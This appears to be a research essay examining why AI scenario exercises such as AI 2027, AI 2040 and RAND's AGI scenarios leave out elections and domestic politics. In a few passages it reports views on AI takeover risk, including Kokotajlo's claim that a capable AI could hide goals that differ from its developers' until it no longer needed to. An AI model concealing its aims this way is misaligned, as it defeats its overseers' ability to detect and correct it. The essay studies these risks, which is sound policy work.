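But public anger never brings a new government to power. This matters most in "Transformation Economy", where companies begin replacing large numbers of workers in 2029. Britain must hold a general election by August of that year. A team that tests a ten-year skills programme against this scenario will learn how the programme performs under mass unemployment, but not whether it would survive a government elected on a promise to stop the technology. The Government Office for Science partly acknowledges this in its list of limitations, which says public trust could prove one of the most important influences on adoption, especially if it led to significant government intervention. But it also says government interventions are out of scope.

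Politics also plays a part in the difference between "Augmented Growth" and "Transformation Economy", two scenarios with the same capability score of 3 out of 5. In "Augmented Growth", social, legal and practical considerations and a shortage of computing power keep humans involved in most tasks, and unemployment stays stable. In "Transformation Economy", companies accept the legal risks of automation because of competition, and only half of the workers they replace find new jobs. How far the law restrains employers is partly a political question, and parties could answer it differently. The scenarios show how much depends on the answer but don't connect it to who governs.

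The rule about British policy does not cover American politics, so the office could have included it. In its report, the office mentions that US policy has moved from prioritising safety to a less regulated approach that puts growth first. This followed the change from Joe Biden's administration to Donald Trump's, but the office presents it as part of a new geopolitical landscape. When the office reviewed its uncertainties for the update, it decided that the old ones still covered what mattered. It added only one, labour displacement, by splitting an existing uncertainty in two.

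### The questions that experts answered

Other organisations have relied on experts to identify the factors that matter. *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, a RAND report (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025), drew on 26 interviews with AI researchers and geopolitical thinkers, some of them former policymakers. One axis of its matrix is whether a single actor or several develop AGI. The other is whether AGI strengthens the United States, strengthens its adversaries, weakens both, or never arrives because development halts. Together they give eight scenarios, with names such as "Cold War 2" and "The AGI Coup".

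The outcome axis measures the power of whole countries. A future in which AGI strengthens the United States but lets one party entrench itself would therefore count as a success for America, in the same column as one in which elections stay fair. Pavel and colleagues discuss some domestic matters, such as relations between government and industry, and suggest that privacy laws, civil liberties and public consultation could slow a democracy's adoption of AGI. But these are lasting features of a political system and would be much the same whoever won the next election.

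RAND's published interview questions may help explain why elections are not among the main themes that Pavel and colleagues report. The interviewers presented several possible futures, distinguished mainly by whether humans manage to govern AGI, and asked which was most likely and which was best. They also asked what would happen if private companies led development while the government struggled to keep up, and what would happen if the government took over. No question mentioned an election or a political party, though interviewees could still have raised the subject because one question invited other scenarios. Pavel and colleagues warn that interviewing mostly AI experts may have tilted the scenarios towards technical factors.

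For *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, published in July 2026, the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, asked more than 350 people to score how concentrated the ability to build frontier AI will be in 2035 and how coherent AI governance will be. They largely agreed that governance will probably be weak, with more than 80 percent scoring its coherence below 50 out of 100. They split on concentration, with 46 percent expecting two or three leading actors and 54 percent expecting dozens.

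The survey then asked how various shocks would change these estimates. One shock, large protests against AI, came from domestic politics. While 54 percent thought such protests would barely affect how concentrated the technology is, 44 percent thought they would make governance more coherent, and only 35 percent expected little effect on governance. More than 70 percent thought a serious accident or a binding treaty would make governance more coherent. These answers suggest that domestic politics matters more in an exercise that measures governance than in one that measures how concentrated the technology is. Protests are also a weaker test of domestic politics than elections, because protesters have to persuade a government that voters could replace.

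Chris McGuire, one of the Council's own fellows, expects much more from voters. In *The Coming AI Backlash*, he predicts that AI policy will be the most important issue in the 2028 presidential election, though it played no part in 2024. He thinks that disruption to jobs, civil liberties and security will create too much political pressure for America to leave AI unregulated. If he is right, forecasts of AI governance in 2035 depend heavily on the presidential elections of 2028 and 2032.

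Some scenarios mention democracy often but leave out elections. The AI company Anthropic has published two scenarios for the United States and China in 2028. It argues that democracies must lead in AI so that authoritarian regimes don't set the rules, using "democracies" to mean one side in a contest between states. The United States will elect a president in 2028, and the winner will decide whether to continue the policies that such a lead depends on.

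The Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, likewise treats states as single units. Its workshop report *AI National Security Scenarios* urges governments to prepare for a full range of developments, including AGI or superintelligence within five years, a period that always includes at least one American presidential election. The report lists dangers such as attacks by rogue actors and the decline of nations that adopt AI too slowly.

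### One team for the United States

Games might suit politics better than grids do, since people can quarrel in ways that a grid can't represent. *Intelligence Rising* is a role-playing game about the race to AGI. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a session in Paris with 12 players, who were former government officials, academics and AI researchers. An hour in, when the game had reached 2026, the US team blocked all chip exports to China. The moderator told the players that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan.

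A team that speaks for a whole country is almost automatically a unitary actor. Its members may disagree, but they don't have to face Congress, voters, or chip companies that stand to lose sales. It is also awkward for such a team to lose an election, because the moderator would have to dismiss the players or ask them to pursue aims they had just argued against. Games can get around this inconvenience, as the AI Futures Project did in an exercise that included a change of administration.

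### Whether politics lost a ranking

The table places the exercises on a scale of absent, held fixed, narrated and varied. It includes the study by Kilian and colleagues that Convergence Analysis uses in its work on AI scenarios.

| Exercise | Date | Axes | Domestic politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kilian and colleagues | 2023 | 14 variables, including race dynamics and the region that leads in AI | Absent |
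| CFG | 2025 | 9 parameters; headline axes are fast or gradual progress and centralised or decentralised development | Narrated; the 2024 US election was a candidate parameter |
| Pavel and colleagues (RAND) | 2025 | Number of AGI developers; effect on national power | Held fixed |
| Sullivan and Feldman | 2026 | Superintelligence or bounded progress; ease of catching up; China racing or not | Held fixed |
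| Government Office for Science | 2026 | Capability, access, security, adoption, labour displacement, global cooperation | Narrated; public opinion varies, the government does not |
| Council on Foreign Relations | 2026 | Concentration of capability; coherence of governance | Absent from the axes; protests are a possible shock |
| *Intelligence Rising* | Repeated sessions | Players' moves and the moderator's rulings | Held fixed, with one team as the United States |

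Most of these exercises never ranked electoral politics against other factors, so their published methods don't show that capability and alignment crowded it out. Only CFG's method shows such a comparison, and there the election passed the test of importance but was excluded because of its position in the causal chain. The British office excluded its own government's policy before it compared anything. RAND's interviewers didn't ask about elections, and Sullivan and Feldman go straight to their three questions without describing a longer list.

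Alignment is also unlikely to have displaced domestic politics, since it often has no axis either. Sullivan and Feldman save it for a later version of their matrix, and Pavel and colleagues treat it as a difficulty that underlies all eight scenarios. Geopolitics is a likelier substitute because relations between states appear more regularly, as an axis or, in RAND's case, as the outcome that the scenarios measure. A planner who lists the US-China race under "political" in a checklist such as PESTLE may see no need to add the next election.

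The agreement among these exercises is weaker evidence than it looks, because their authors have worked together. The experts who advised CFG included Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, three people from the Centre for International Governance Innovation, one from RAND and one from Convergence Analysis. CFG's researchers also met regularly with other scenario writers in a study group that Convergence Analysis founded, where they criticised one another's drafts. These exchanges probably improved the scenarios, but they also make it more likely that a factor missing from one exercise will be missing from the rest.

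## The case that the omission is a sound simplification

Writers of AI scenarios rarely explain why they leave out elections and ideology, but they do defend similar choices, such as setting alignment aside or assuming that a government wants to act. These defences suggest five arguments for the omission. Two are about the world, and hold that technical facts or the rivalry with China might leave every government in much the same position. The other three are about method and hold up better, though one of them justifies leaving out wars and accidents but not elections.

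### Technical facts that bind every government

One argument is that alignment doesn't depend on politics. This is a reconstruction, since the people who supply its premises don't use them to justify leaving out elections. An AI system's behavior depends on how its developers trained it. If nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, a Democratic president and a Republican one would lose control of it in the same way, so an exercise with few axes should use them for alignment difficulty and the pace of progress.

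The case draws partly on Daniel Kokotajlo's view that, under current conditions, AIs would more likely than not turn on us, as quoted in Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) write-up of his 80,000 Hours interview. He explains that the usual method of making technology safe by finding and fixing faults may not work here. A capable AI could realise that its aims differ from those its developers intended, and hide this until it no longer needed to. Regulators appointed by either party could miss such a fault.

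Scott Alexander writes on Astral Codex Ten that if *AI 2027* is right, the world could go from basically normal to being controlled by a superintelligence within a year or two. He thinks even a nimble and competent government would have trouble responding in time. A crisis that short might not include a presidential election.

But a short crisis makes the previous election matter more. Whoever is in office when it starts will handle it with their own appointees and beliefs, and voters will have no chance to replace them before it ends. A fast scenario can leave out the next election, but it still needs some assumptions about the president.

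People who worry about alignment also tend to think that effort makes a large difference. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, compares five plans that differ in the commitment they require. (His letters don't match the plans in *AI 2040*.) He estimates the risk of an AI takeover at 7 percent under the most ambitious plan and 75 percent when almost nobody makes a dedicated effort. These are one researcher's estimates. Much of the effort would also have to come from AI companies, whose staff and leaders he considers crucial, so an election could account for only part of the difference in risk, though even that part would be large.

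Kokotajlo takes a similar position. He doubts that researchers could solve alignment in a few months, but thinks they probably could with enough time and a well-executed Plan A, in which governments provide that time.

So the argument holds if alignment is either so hard that no achievable delay would be enough or so easy that companies will manage it unaided. In both cases, the party in power has little effect on whether humans keep control of AI. Between those extremes, the party in power could have a large effect. Even if alignment proves easy, someone has to decide whom the aligned systems obey. Kokotajlo points out that superintelligence, unlike nuclear weapons, would be very effective in a country's internal political struggles.

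### A rival that leaves little choice

Another argument is that competition between states pushes every administration the same way. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report on how AI might progress beyond human level, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) list seven things that could slow that progress. One is a deliberate slowdown through regulation or a public backlash, but they think military and economic competition might override it.

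The case draws on a theory that Allan Dafoe calls "military–economic adaptationism". It holds that states tend to survive and expand if they adopt technologies that make them richer and stronger, and tend to lose influence or disappear if they resist them. The theory is about states, so applying it to political parties is a reconstruction. Applied this way, it implies that a president who had promised to restrain AI would take office, see what China was doing, and carry on much as the other candidate would have.

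The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, an essay from October 2025, offers a test that can lead to the same conclusion. The test is whether the world in a scenario is in equilibrium, meaning that every actor has already done whatever best serves its interests, given its constraints and what the others are doing. If a scenario shows China keeping an agreement it would gain by breaking, the author has to explain why. An author who applies the test to Washington might decide that any president would face the same incentives and make the same choice.

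One commenter on the essay thinks the test fails for Donald Trump, whose tariffs and export controls seemed to follow ego or whim rather than any national interest. If Xi Jinping insulted Trump on television over AI, the commenter suggests, American policy might change a great deal even though America's incentives would hardly change. The AI Futures Project partly allows for this. It accepts that actors don't always serve their own interests well, and asks authors to give reasons when an actor doesn't.

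A deeper problem is that "Washington" has no single set of interests. Presidents want to stay in office, and their opponents want to replace them. The equilibrium test favors including elections if it is applied to these people instead of the country, because a candidate may win votes with a policy that weakens America against China. Another reader, commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement of *AI 2040*, suggests that a government takeover of the AI companies could be a popular promise. If AI dominated a campaign, the candidates would try to outdo each other, and the simplest drastic proposal might win. The reader adds that most politicians see AI and China as separate issues, and that rivalry with China can't determine a president's AI policy unless the president connects the two.

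Dafoe's theory also concerns how states fare over long periods. A country can follow a disadvantageous policy for years before a rival overtakes it, whereas a presidential term lasts only four years. Genewein and colleagues claim only that rivalry may override a slowdown, and they also describe how a large, visible accident could make further progress politically impossible.

The rivalry probably rules out some policies for any president, such as ignoring China altogether. But a president could still choose between racing, sabotage and a treaty, and *AI 2040* treats all three as open to the winner of the 2028 election. The theory can't settle how similar administrations are, so that has to be checked against the policy record.

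### Nearcasting and the value of a fixed background

A better argument is that holding politics fixed makes other questions easier to answer. Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, developed this idea in 2022 as "nearcasting". He wanted to know what people could usefully do about transformative AI, meaning AI that speeds up science and technology so much that the world soon becomes deeply unfamiliar. This is hard to know because an action that helps under one theory of how AI will develop may do harm under another, and the important events could be decades away.

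Nearcasting means answering questions about transformative AI as if it were to arrive in a world otherwise much like today's. Karnofsky explains on his blog, Cold Takes, that someone nearcasting starts with the situation that is easiest to picture and closest to the present, then asks how that picture might be wrong if events go differently.

He took the name from "nowcasting", and his example is an election nowcast by the website FiveThirtyEight. It estimated who would win if the vote took place that day, which is easier than predicting the result on the actual date.

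Karnofsky's own nearcast concerns a fictional company, Magma, which has good reason to think it can build transformative AI within about a year. Magma can delay releasing a system by 6 to 24 months for safety without a less careful competitor releasing one first. Training methods and most other conditions are similar to those of 2022. He later adds a fictional international agency that monitors AI projects, and assumes that both organisations mean well.

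With this background fixed, Karnofsky can ask how Magma should reduce the risk of misalignment, which information it should share, and when the agency should urge governments to stop a dangerous project. If the governments changed too, it would be harder to tell whether an answer depended on Magma's safety measures or on who was in power.

Karnofsky gives two further reasons for starting close to the present. If transformative AI comes soon, people will have little time to react, so thinking about that case beforehand is especially useful. Authors can also repeat the exercise as the world changes and see whether their advice changes too. He doesn't claim the method is very accurate, and he expects any nearcast to look silly in some respects afterwards.

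*From AGI to ASI* takes the same approach to alignment. To concentrate on technology, Genewein and colleagues assume that researchers will solve alignment well enough. They call this a "working assumption", say it is by no means a given, and warn that progress could slow if it proves wrong, because people can't make good use of systems they can't control. They also leave legal and regulatory limits out of their discussion of how fast computing power will grow. Readers can therefore see what the conclusions depend on.

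The Government Office for Science left British policy out of its scenarios for a similar reason. One of its main findings is that AI could cause serious, possibly existential, harm if governments don't intervene, and ministers can use that as a baseline for judging a policy.

This is the strongest of the five arguments because an author can think elections matter a great deal and still set them aside to study something else.

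The drawback is that a result under one government may not hold under another. Suppose a licensing law would halve the risk of an AI disaster under a president who enforced it, and do nothing under a president who didn't. Participants would recommend the law if their exercise included only the first president, and would consider it useless if it included only the second. Keeping the president fixed is harmless if a law works equally well under different presidents, but an exercise with one president can't show whether it does.

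A fixed background also goes out of date. The Biden administration, which was in office when Karnofsky wrote, left in January 2025. A change like that matters for a plan meant to last a decade, though hardly for a crisis expected within a year. Karnofsky's second step, asking how the picture might be off, gives authors an obvious opportunity to change the government. He counts politics among the things that could greatly affect how transformative AI turns out. Authors who stop after the first step are in effect predicting that politics will stay the same.

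### Assuming that a government will act

Another argument is that a prescriptive scenario has to assume political will to test whether its plan would work. The AI Futures Project makes a large part of this argument in its essay on scenario scrutiny. It asks anyone with a plan for advanced AI to write a plausible story in which the plan makes the world better. If they can't, something is probably wrong with the plan.

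Legal liability, for example, would make AI developers pay for the harm their systems cause. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain has to choose between using an AI that it doesn't trust and losing its lead to DeepCent, which is only two months behind. A liability law might have prevented some risky releases earlier, but it wouldn't resolve this dilemma. An author who has to write the next scene will notice that, while someone arguing for liability in general terms could easily miss it.

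The group found a fault in its own plan in the same way while writing *AI 2040*. The group wanted the United States and China to agree to a pause before either had an AI that could outperform the best programmers, but realised that much of the technology for checking compliance didn't exist yet. It then added a crash programme to develop that technology. If the president in the story had rejected the agreement at the start, the group might never have discovered the problem.

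A plan can also be useful before any government wants it, even if it doesn't forecast the next election. Alexander cites the economist Milton Friedman's view that real political change happens only during crises, and that whoever has a plausible plan ready then shapes what comes next. He also reports Kokotajlo's hope that Plan A will serve as a minimum standard, so that when a politician proposes something else for AI, voters can ask whether it would turn out as well.

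Dave Friedman replies that a stress test can't just assume the political transformation the policy depends on. He notes that the authors' own analysis gives the agreement a roughly 48 percent chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years.

The AI Futures Project's essay supports part of his objection, since it lists hidden optimistic assumptions among the faults a scenario should expose. It suggests looking for them by asking, for example, what would happen if alignment were much harder than expected, if a chief executive secretly wanted to be a dictator, or if China had time to build its own chip supply chain. None of these examples involves a change of government.

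The argument holds if the assumption covers only the first president's decision to begin Plan A. Assuming that every later president is willing too makes it impossible to tell whether a plan could survive a hostile successor. The group's essay recommends scenarios with different branch points and policies that would work in many plausible worlds. A version of *AI 2040* in which an opponent of Plan A wins the 2032 election would follow that advice.

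### Why the likeliest story has no surprises

The last argument applies to modal paths such as *AI 2027*. Max Harms, in his essay for MIRI, calls that scenario "unrealistically smooth", but he doesn't think adding surprises would have fixed this. In reality, the president might put extreme tariffs on AI chips, terrorists might carry out a major attack, or the head of an important company might turn out to be a criminal. Including a couple of such events would make the story look more like real history but less likely to come true, because each particular event is improbable.

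Suppose that ten independent shocks could each disrupt a scenario, and that each has a 10 percent chance of happening. An author considers them one at a time and leaves each one out because it has a 90 percent chance of not happening. The chance that none of them happens is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 percent, so the chance that at least one happens is about 65 percent.

| What happens | Probability |
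|---|---|
| No shocks | 34.9% |
| One particular shock and no others | 3.9% |
| Exactly one shock, whichever it is | 38.7% |
| Two or more shocks | 26.4% |

A story with none of the ten shocks will probably turn out wrong, but it is nine times as likely as a story with only one particular shock. An author who can write only one story and wants the most likely one should therefore leave out all ten, though a planner who relies on that story alone will probably be surprised.

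Harms thinks a story without surprises will tend to run too fast, because some surprises would speed AI up but others could slow it down by much more. He compares this to the planning fallacy, in which people imagine each step of a project going as expected and underestimate how long the whole project will take.

Readers can easily forget that even the most likely scenario is improbable. The AI Futures Project warns that people overestimate the probability of events they can easily imagine, and that a detailed scenario makes its events easy to imagine. It also admits that a narrative is a poor way to express probabilities, since a writer cannot naturally say that the United States nationalises AGI "with 38% probability".

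The argument justifies leaving out wars and accidents, but not an American presidential election, which takes place on a date fixed by law and so can't be left out as improbable. The result is also often close. In the seven presidential elections from 2000 to 2024, the popular vote margin exceeded five points only once, and the White House changed parties five times.

Suppose the favourite in the next election has a 55 percent chance of winning, regardless of the ten shocks. A story in which the favourite wins and no shocks occur has a probability of about 19 percent. The same story with the other candidate winning has a probability of about 16 percent. A story in which the favourite wins and only one particular shock occurs has a probability of about 2 percent. An author choosing a second story by likelihood alone should therefore change the winner before adding any of the shocks.

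A close election isn't necessarily the best place to branch a scenario, because other uncertainties can be just as close. The safety committee in *AI 2027* splits 6–4, and its vote may deserve a branch more than the election does if its consequences are larger. But the author then has to compare the consequences, and can't dismiss the election as an unlikely complication.

The problem gets worse in longer scenarios because they span more elections. If three elections each have a 55 percent favourite, the chance that all three favourites win is only about 17 percent. A scenario in which everything goes smoothly partly hides this, because it leaves out the delays that would extend it past another election.

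The argument is stronger for ideology, which has no fixed date and no short list of outcomes. In the interview that Rodriguez and Cox summarise, Kokotajlo predicts that in the world of Plan A, today's political factions would be totally destroyed and rebuilt by 2037. He expects new ideologies to replace many of the old ones, as happened during the Industrial Revolution. Any particular new ideology would be a guess, like any one of the ten shocks, so an author who wants the most likely story has a reason not to invent one. But assuming that today's beliefs will stay the same until 2037 is also a guess, and a poor one if Kokotajlo is right.

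## The case that the omission is a blind spot

*AI 2040* depends on the American government keeping one policy for more than a decade, under at least two presidents. Its critics object that it treats that government as a single decision-maker that never changes its mind. These simplifications do little harm in a story that covers a few months, but they matter more the longer the story runs.

### A government that acts as one person

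In the scenario, an alarmed president chooses a strategy, and about three years later inspectors are accounting for nearly all the world's AI chips. Friedman lists those whose cooperation this would take and points out that winning an election doesn't put a president in command of them all. Private companies own the laboratories and data centres. Congress writes the laws and controls spending, and the courts hear claims about property and the Constitution. Federal agencies have overlapping powers, and the states influence where anyone can build a data centre or a power station. A formal treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present.

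Friedman adds that states are good at some tasks and bad at others. China can finance infrastructure and direct its companies, but it is poorly suited to independent audits or honest disclosure of military work. The United States has stronger courts and more private expertise, but can't quickly reorganise an industry. He thinks Plan A gives each country the other's strengths, so that America suddenly commands its companies and China becomes transparent.

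Friedman's other main point is that a country may no longer have a reason to stay in an agreement after its leaders or relative power change, and inspections that detect violations can't give it one. He would therefore begin with narrow obligations and limited inspections. Either side could reverse its concessions, withdrawal would require notice, and Congress would pass laws designed to survive a change of leader.

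This is a strong criticism of how the scenario handles institutions, but Friedman mentions changes of leadership only as one pressure among several and doesn't estimate how much they matter. His alternative, a gradual series of small agreements, could also come too late if AI research becomes fully automated around the end of 2028, which is Kokotajlo's median estimate.

*Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* answers a similar charge about *AI 2040*. Krier, who once worked for the British government, had called the plan deeply naive about politics. The response defends the idea that China would want a deal, but says little about Congress. It argues that the president can already take control of an AI company whenever he wants under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for directing industry for national defence, and that he could also cut off a company's revenue with export controls.

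History suggests this is too simple. Harry Truman seized most of the country's steel mills in April 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled two months later that he had no power to do so. The case shows that courts can stop a president in wartime, though not that a seizure under the 1950 law would fail, because Truman had not relied on that law. A new president can also undo what a predecessor did without Congress. The *2025 AI Action Plan* lists among President Trump's achievements that he rescinded his predecessor's executive order on AI.

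The day after publishing the scenario, AI Futures Project conceded part of the criticism in *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, a list of research it would like to see. The group says it is "much more knowledgeable about AI than the politics of AI" and is especially uncertain about American domestic governance. It expects an angry public to demand regulation and industry to bring tens of trillions of dollars' worth of pressure against it. The group asks others to design a regulator that companies can't capture and to study how often international deals decline.

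The same list includes a call for people who understand politics to work on "the geopolitics of AGI". The specific questions are how the Chinese Communist Party would regard such a deal and whether an easier version would keep most of the benefits. The second question could cover Congress and voters, but it doesn't mention them.

### What candidates may want instead

Plan A also depends on the winner of the 2028 election thinking about AI in a particular way. The same reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement who saw a takeover of the AI companies as a popular promise points out that the country's leaders have by then adopted the AI safety community's framework. They believe that superintelligence is coming and that any AI policy must take account of the race with China. The reader thinks an ordinary presidential candidate would find the whole idea of superintelligence absurd.

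The reader also complains that none of the scenario's plans includes such a takeover. The United States once banned alcohol, so a takeover isn't necessarily too drastic for American politics. It would damage Plan A, which depends on several companies in several countries reaching the frontier so that nobody has a monopoly. The authors say in their reply to Krier that they don't propose nationalisation, but a candidate could still run on it.

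The way possible candidates talked about AI in the summer of 2026 gives this case some support. For *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026), Axios asked nearly 20 Democrats whether they backed Senator Bernie Sanders's call for AI companies to stop building machines that humans can't control. Only one answered directly, none endorsed the call, and about half didn't respond. Those who did respond talked mostly about who should pay for data centres' electricity and whether towns should be able to refuse the centres.

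Positions on data centres were also changing quickly and didn't follow party lines. In the 2026 midterms, some candidates from both parties supported a pause on building them. Governors who had welcomed data centres turned against them, and a progressive pollster told Axios he worried that Vice President Vance might back a moratorium before most Democrats did. A president elected on such a promise might slow AI down considerably out of concern about electricity bills, without any plan for inspections in China.

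The Axios survey covered only one party, more than two years before the election. Kokotajlo also gave 80,000 Hours a reason not to treat such evidence as decisive. People in Washington, he said, know what is politically feasible now but are bad at predicting what will be feasible after a few years of advanced AI. Politicians have often ended up doing the opposite of what they said two years earlier. This is a good answer to people who say that no president would ever propose Plan A, but it makes the plan's later years less believable, because politicians who come to support a deal within two years can turn against it just as fast.

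Kokotajlo now wishes the scenario had shown the United States regulating its own companies first and then asking China to do the same. He thinks that China would take the talks more seriously and that the United States would benefit at once if AI advanced faster than expected. This brings him closer to Friedman, but it makes the first step depend more on Congress and the voters.

### Three explanations of one crisis

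Political scientists have long argued about what they lose by treating a state as one person. The best-known work is Graham Allison's *Essence of Decision* (1971), which explains the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 three times, each time with a different model of government.

Allison's rational actor model treats each state as a single actor that weighs its options and picks the best. On this account, the United States blockaded Cuba because a blockade pressured Moscow without starting a war.

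Graham Allison's organisational model treats a government as a collection of large organisations that follow routines. It explains Soviet behaviour in Cuba that is hard to explain with the rational actor model. The Soviet Union shipped its missiles there in great secrecy, but its troops then built the launch sites in the standard layout, without camouflage, which let American analysts recognise them from the air. Nobody in Moscow had decided to reveal the missiles, and the construction crews were following their usual routine.

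His model of governmental politics treats a decision as the result of bargaining among people with different jobs and interests. Kennedy's advisers disagreed about whether to bomb the sites or blockade the island. The midterm elections were weeks away, and Republican senators had been accusing the president of ignoring the Soviet build-up.

*AI 2040* and most other AI exercises use something close to the rational actor model, which hides assumptions about authority. As a reader of the AI Futures Project's essay on scenario scrutiny points out, every scenario has to settle who may decide, who can override them and who will obey without being forced, and authors usually do this without noticing. Someone who appears to be one of the essay's authors replied to the reader who objected to its equilibrium test, defending the test only as a sanity check for plans.

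Stephen Krasner objected to Allison's work in *Are Bureaucracies Important?* (1972), arguing that presidents choose their senior officials and decide whom to listen to, so a president's own values explain more than bargaining between departments does. He also feared that blaming the bureaucracy would excuse elected leaders from responsibility. If Krasner is right, an exercise with room for only one domestic complication should vary who is president rather than add the Department of Commerce.

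### A deal has to win at home

Robert Putnam's *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988) describes an international negotiation as a game that leaders play at two tables. They bargain with foreign governments at one, and with legislators, parties and interest groups at the other. Putnam calls the set of agreements that would gain enough support at home a country's "win-set". Two countries can make a deal only if their win-sets overlap.

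In a simplified version of Plan A, with invented numbers, the United States and China have to agree only on how much of America's AI lead China may close. China will accept any deal that lets it close at least 40 percent. The president's supporters in Congress will accept at most 60 percent, so the two sides settle on 50. Then an election brings in a Congress and a president who will accept at most 30. China hasn't cheated and the technology hasn't changed, but a deal is no longer possible. An exercise that treats Washington as a single actor can't represent this, and its players would have to blame the collapse on China or on some new danger.

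Putnam distinguishes a government that chooses to break its word from one that can't keep it because it lacks support at home. He calls the second case involuntary defection. Jimmy Carter signed the SALT II arms treaty with the Soviet Union in 1979, but the Senate never voted on it, partly because Carter asked it to put off the vote after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

Opposition at home can also help a negotiator, who can tell the other side that the Senate would never accept a worse offer. So adding domestic politics to Plan A would not always make a deal less likely or worse for America.

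Which party holds the presidency could change the size of the win-set. A reader of Astral Codex Ten says that only Richard Nixon could have opened relations with China, because his record protected him from charges of being soft on communism. The reader thinks Plan A would likewise need a right-wing president with firm support from the right and at least some trust from the left. If so, terms that would fail under a Democrat might pass under a Republican, though a president with a record like Nixon's may be less inclined to offer them.

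Elections can also affect a deal before they take place. The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticizes the plan for having no procedure for settling disputes. In one episode, set in 2031, American officials want to ban a new training method that Chinese regulators consider safe. The American president calls Xi Jinping, and they bargain, threaten and yell until Xi agrees. How that call goes depends heavily on who the president is.

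In the discussion below the essay, the critic adds that Chinese officials would think about this in advance. Plan A lets either country destroy the other's newer AI hardware, and Beijing might refuse to sign because a senile or unstable American president could one day use that power for no good reason. In an earlier reply to the essay, one of the scenario's authors said that the team had debated how much structure to impose, that even a loose arrangement would improve on the present situation, and that better proposals are welcome, but did not discuss changes of president.

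### Race models have no voters

Formal models of an AI race have no term for domestic politics. A well-known example is *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The chance of disaster is 1 minus the winner's safety level.

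Unlike pure profit-seekers, teams also care who wins. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind losing to a safe rival, and if *e* is 1, it considers that loss as bad as a disaster.

When two teams know each other's capability, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by their enmity, *e*, up to a maximum of 1. If the leader were any more careful, the rival would gain by cutting its own safety and overtaking. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.4, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With enmity of 0.8, safety falls to 0.25 and the chance of disaster rises to 75 percent.

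Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman write about development teams. Readers who apply the model to the United States and China treat each country as a team with one aim and a fixed amount of enmity. But an election could change that enmity. If one candidate would bring it to 0.4 and the other to 0.8, the choice between them changes the risk by 25 percentage points. Halving the lead at the lower level of enmity would change the risk by the same amount.

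The model is still useful because it shows that enmity makes a race more dangerous, whoever is in office. But a planner can't use it to estimate how much enmity to expect in 2033, or to judge whether a policy that is safe at an enmity level of 0.4 will still be safe after the next election.

### One year, ten years, forty years

One possible explanation for the omission is the length of time the exercises cover. An American administration is close to fixed over a single year, and over many decades one might hope that different kinds of government will balance out. An author thinking of either case could feel fairly justified in leaving elections out.

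The length of the AI Futures Project's own games affects whether elections figure in them. Most of the games begin a few months before AI research is automated and cover about a year, which rarely gives voters a chance to replace anyone. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the public in these games is very angry but usually doesn't accomplish much. The games in which a new administration abandoned a slowdown covered several years.

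The hope that governments will balance out over decades holds for some policies and fails for others. Suppose that one party spends $1 billion a year on alignment research and the other spends $3 billion, and that each is equally likely to win any election. Over ten presidential terms the average will probably be close to $2 billion, and what matters is the total. A treaty is different because a single hostile president can end it, and friendly ones before or after don't make up for that. If a deal has an 85 percent chance of surviving each election, its chances get worse the longer it has to last:

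| Presidential elections | Roughly how long | Chance that the deal survives them all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 years | 85% |
| 2 | 8 years | 72% |
| 5 | 20 years | 44% |
| 10 | 40 years | 20% |

A ten-year deal that starts in 2029 spans the presidential elections of 2032 and 2036. If it has the same 85 percent chance of surviving each one, its chance of surviving both is 0.85 × 0.85, or about 72 percent. Elections alone would then give it about a 28 percent chance of failing.

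Plan A, as Friedman reports it, puts the chance of failure from all causes at roughly 48 percent. A passage of its text in *introduction for and reactions to plan a*, a LessWrong discussion, gives a similar figure of about 50 percent by 2040. For two elections alone to produce a 48 percent failure rate, the deal would need only a 72 percent chance of surviving each one, because 0.72 × 0.72 is about 0.52. That seems pessimistic. But if the chance is 85 percent per election, elections would still be as large a threat as all the other dangers together, from cheating to a war over Taiwan, with each group carrying a failure rate of about 28 percent.

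The 85 percent is an assumption, but four nuclear agreements offer a rough check on it:

| Agreement | Presidential elections it met | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in force 1972 | 8 (1972 to 2000) | George W. Bush withdrew in 2002 |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, in force 1988 | 8 (1988 to 2016) | Donald Trump withdrew in 2019 |
| New START, in force 2011 | 4 (2012 to 2024) | It expired in 2026, after Russia suspended its participation |
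| Iran nuclear deal, agreed 2015 | 1 (2016) | Donald Trump withdrew in 2018 |

Together, these agreements went through 21 elections, and an American withdrawal followed three of them, a survival rate of 86 percent per election. Four hand-picked cases aren't conclusive. The sample leaves out agreements that never came into force, such as SALT II, and the presidents who withdrew had other reasons, including Russian violations of the 1988 treaty. Plan A would also require much more from both countries than any of these agreements did, which could make it more valued or more resented.

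The table also weakens the case for one of Friedman's remedies. The Senate had approved both of the treaties that presidents later withdrew from. A law regulating American companies would be harder to undo because only Congress can repeal it, though a president can enforce it weakly.

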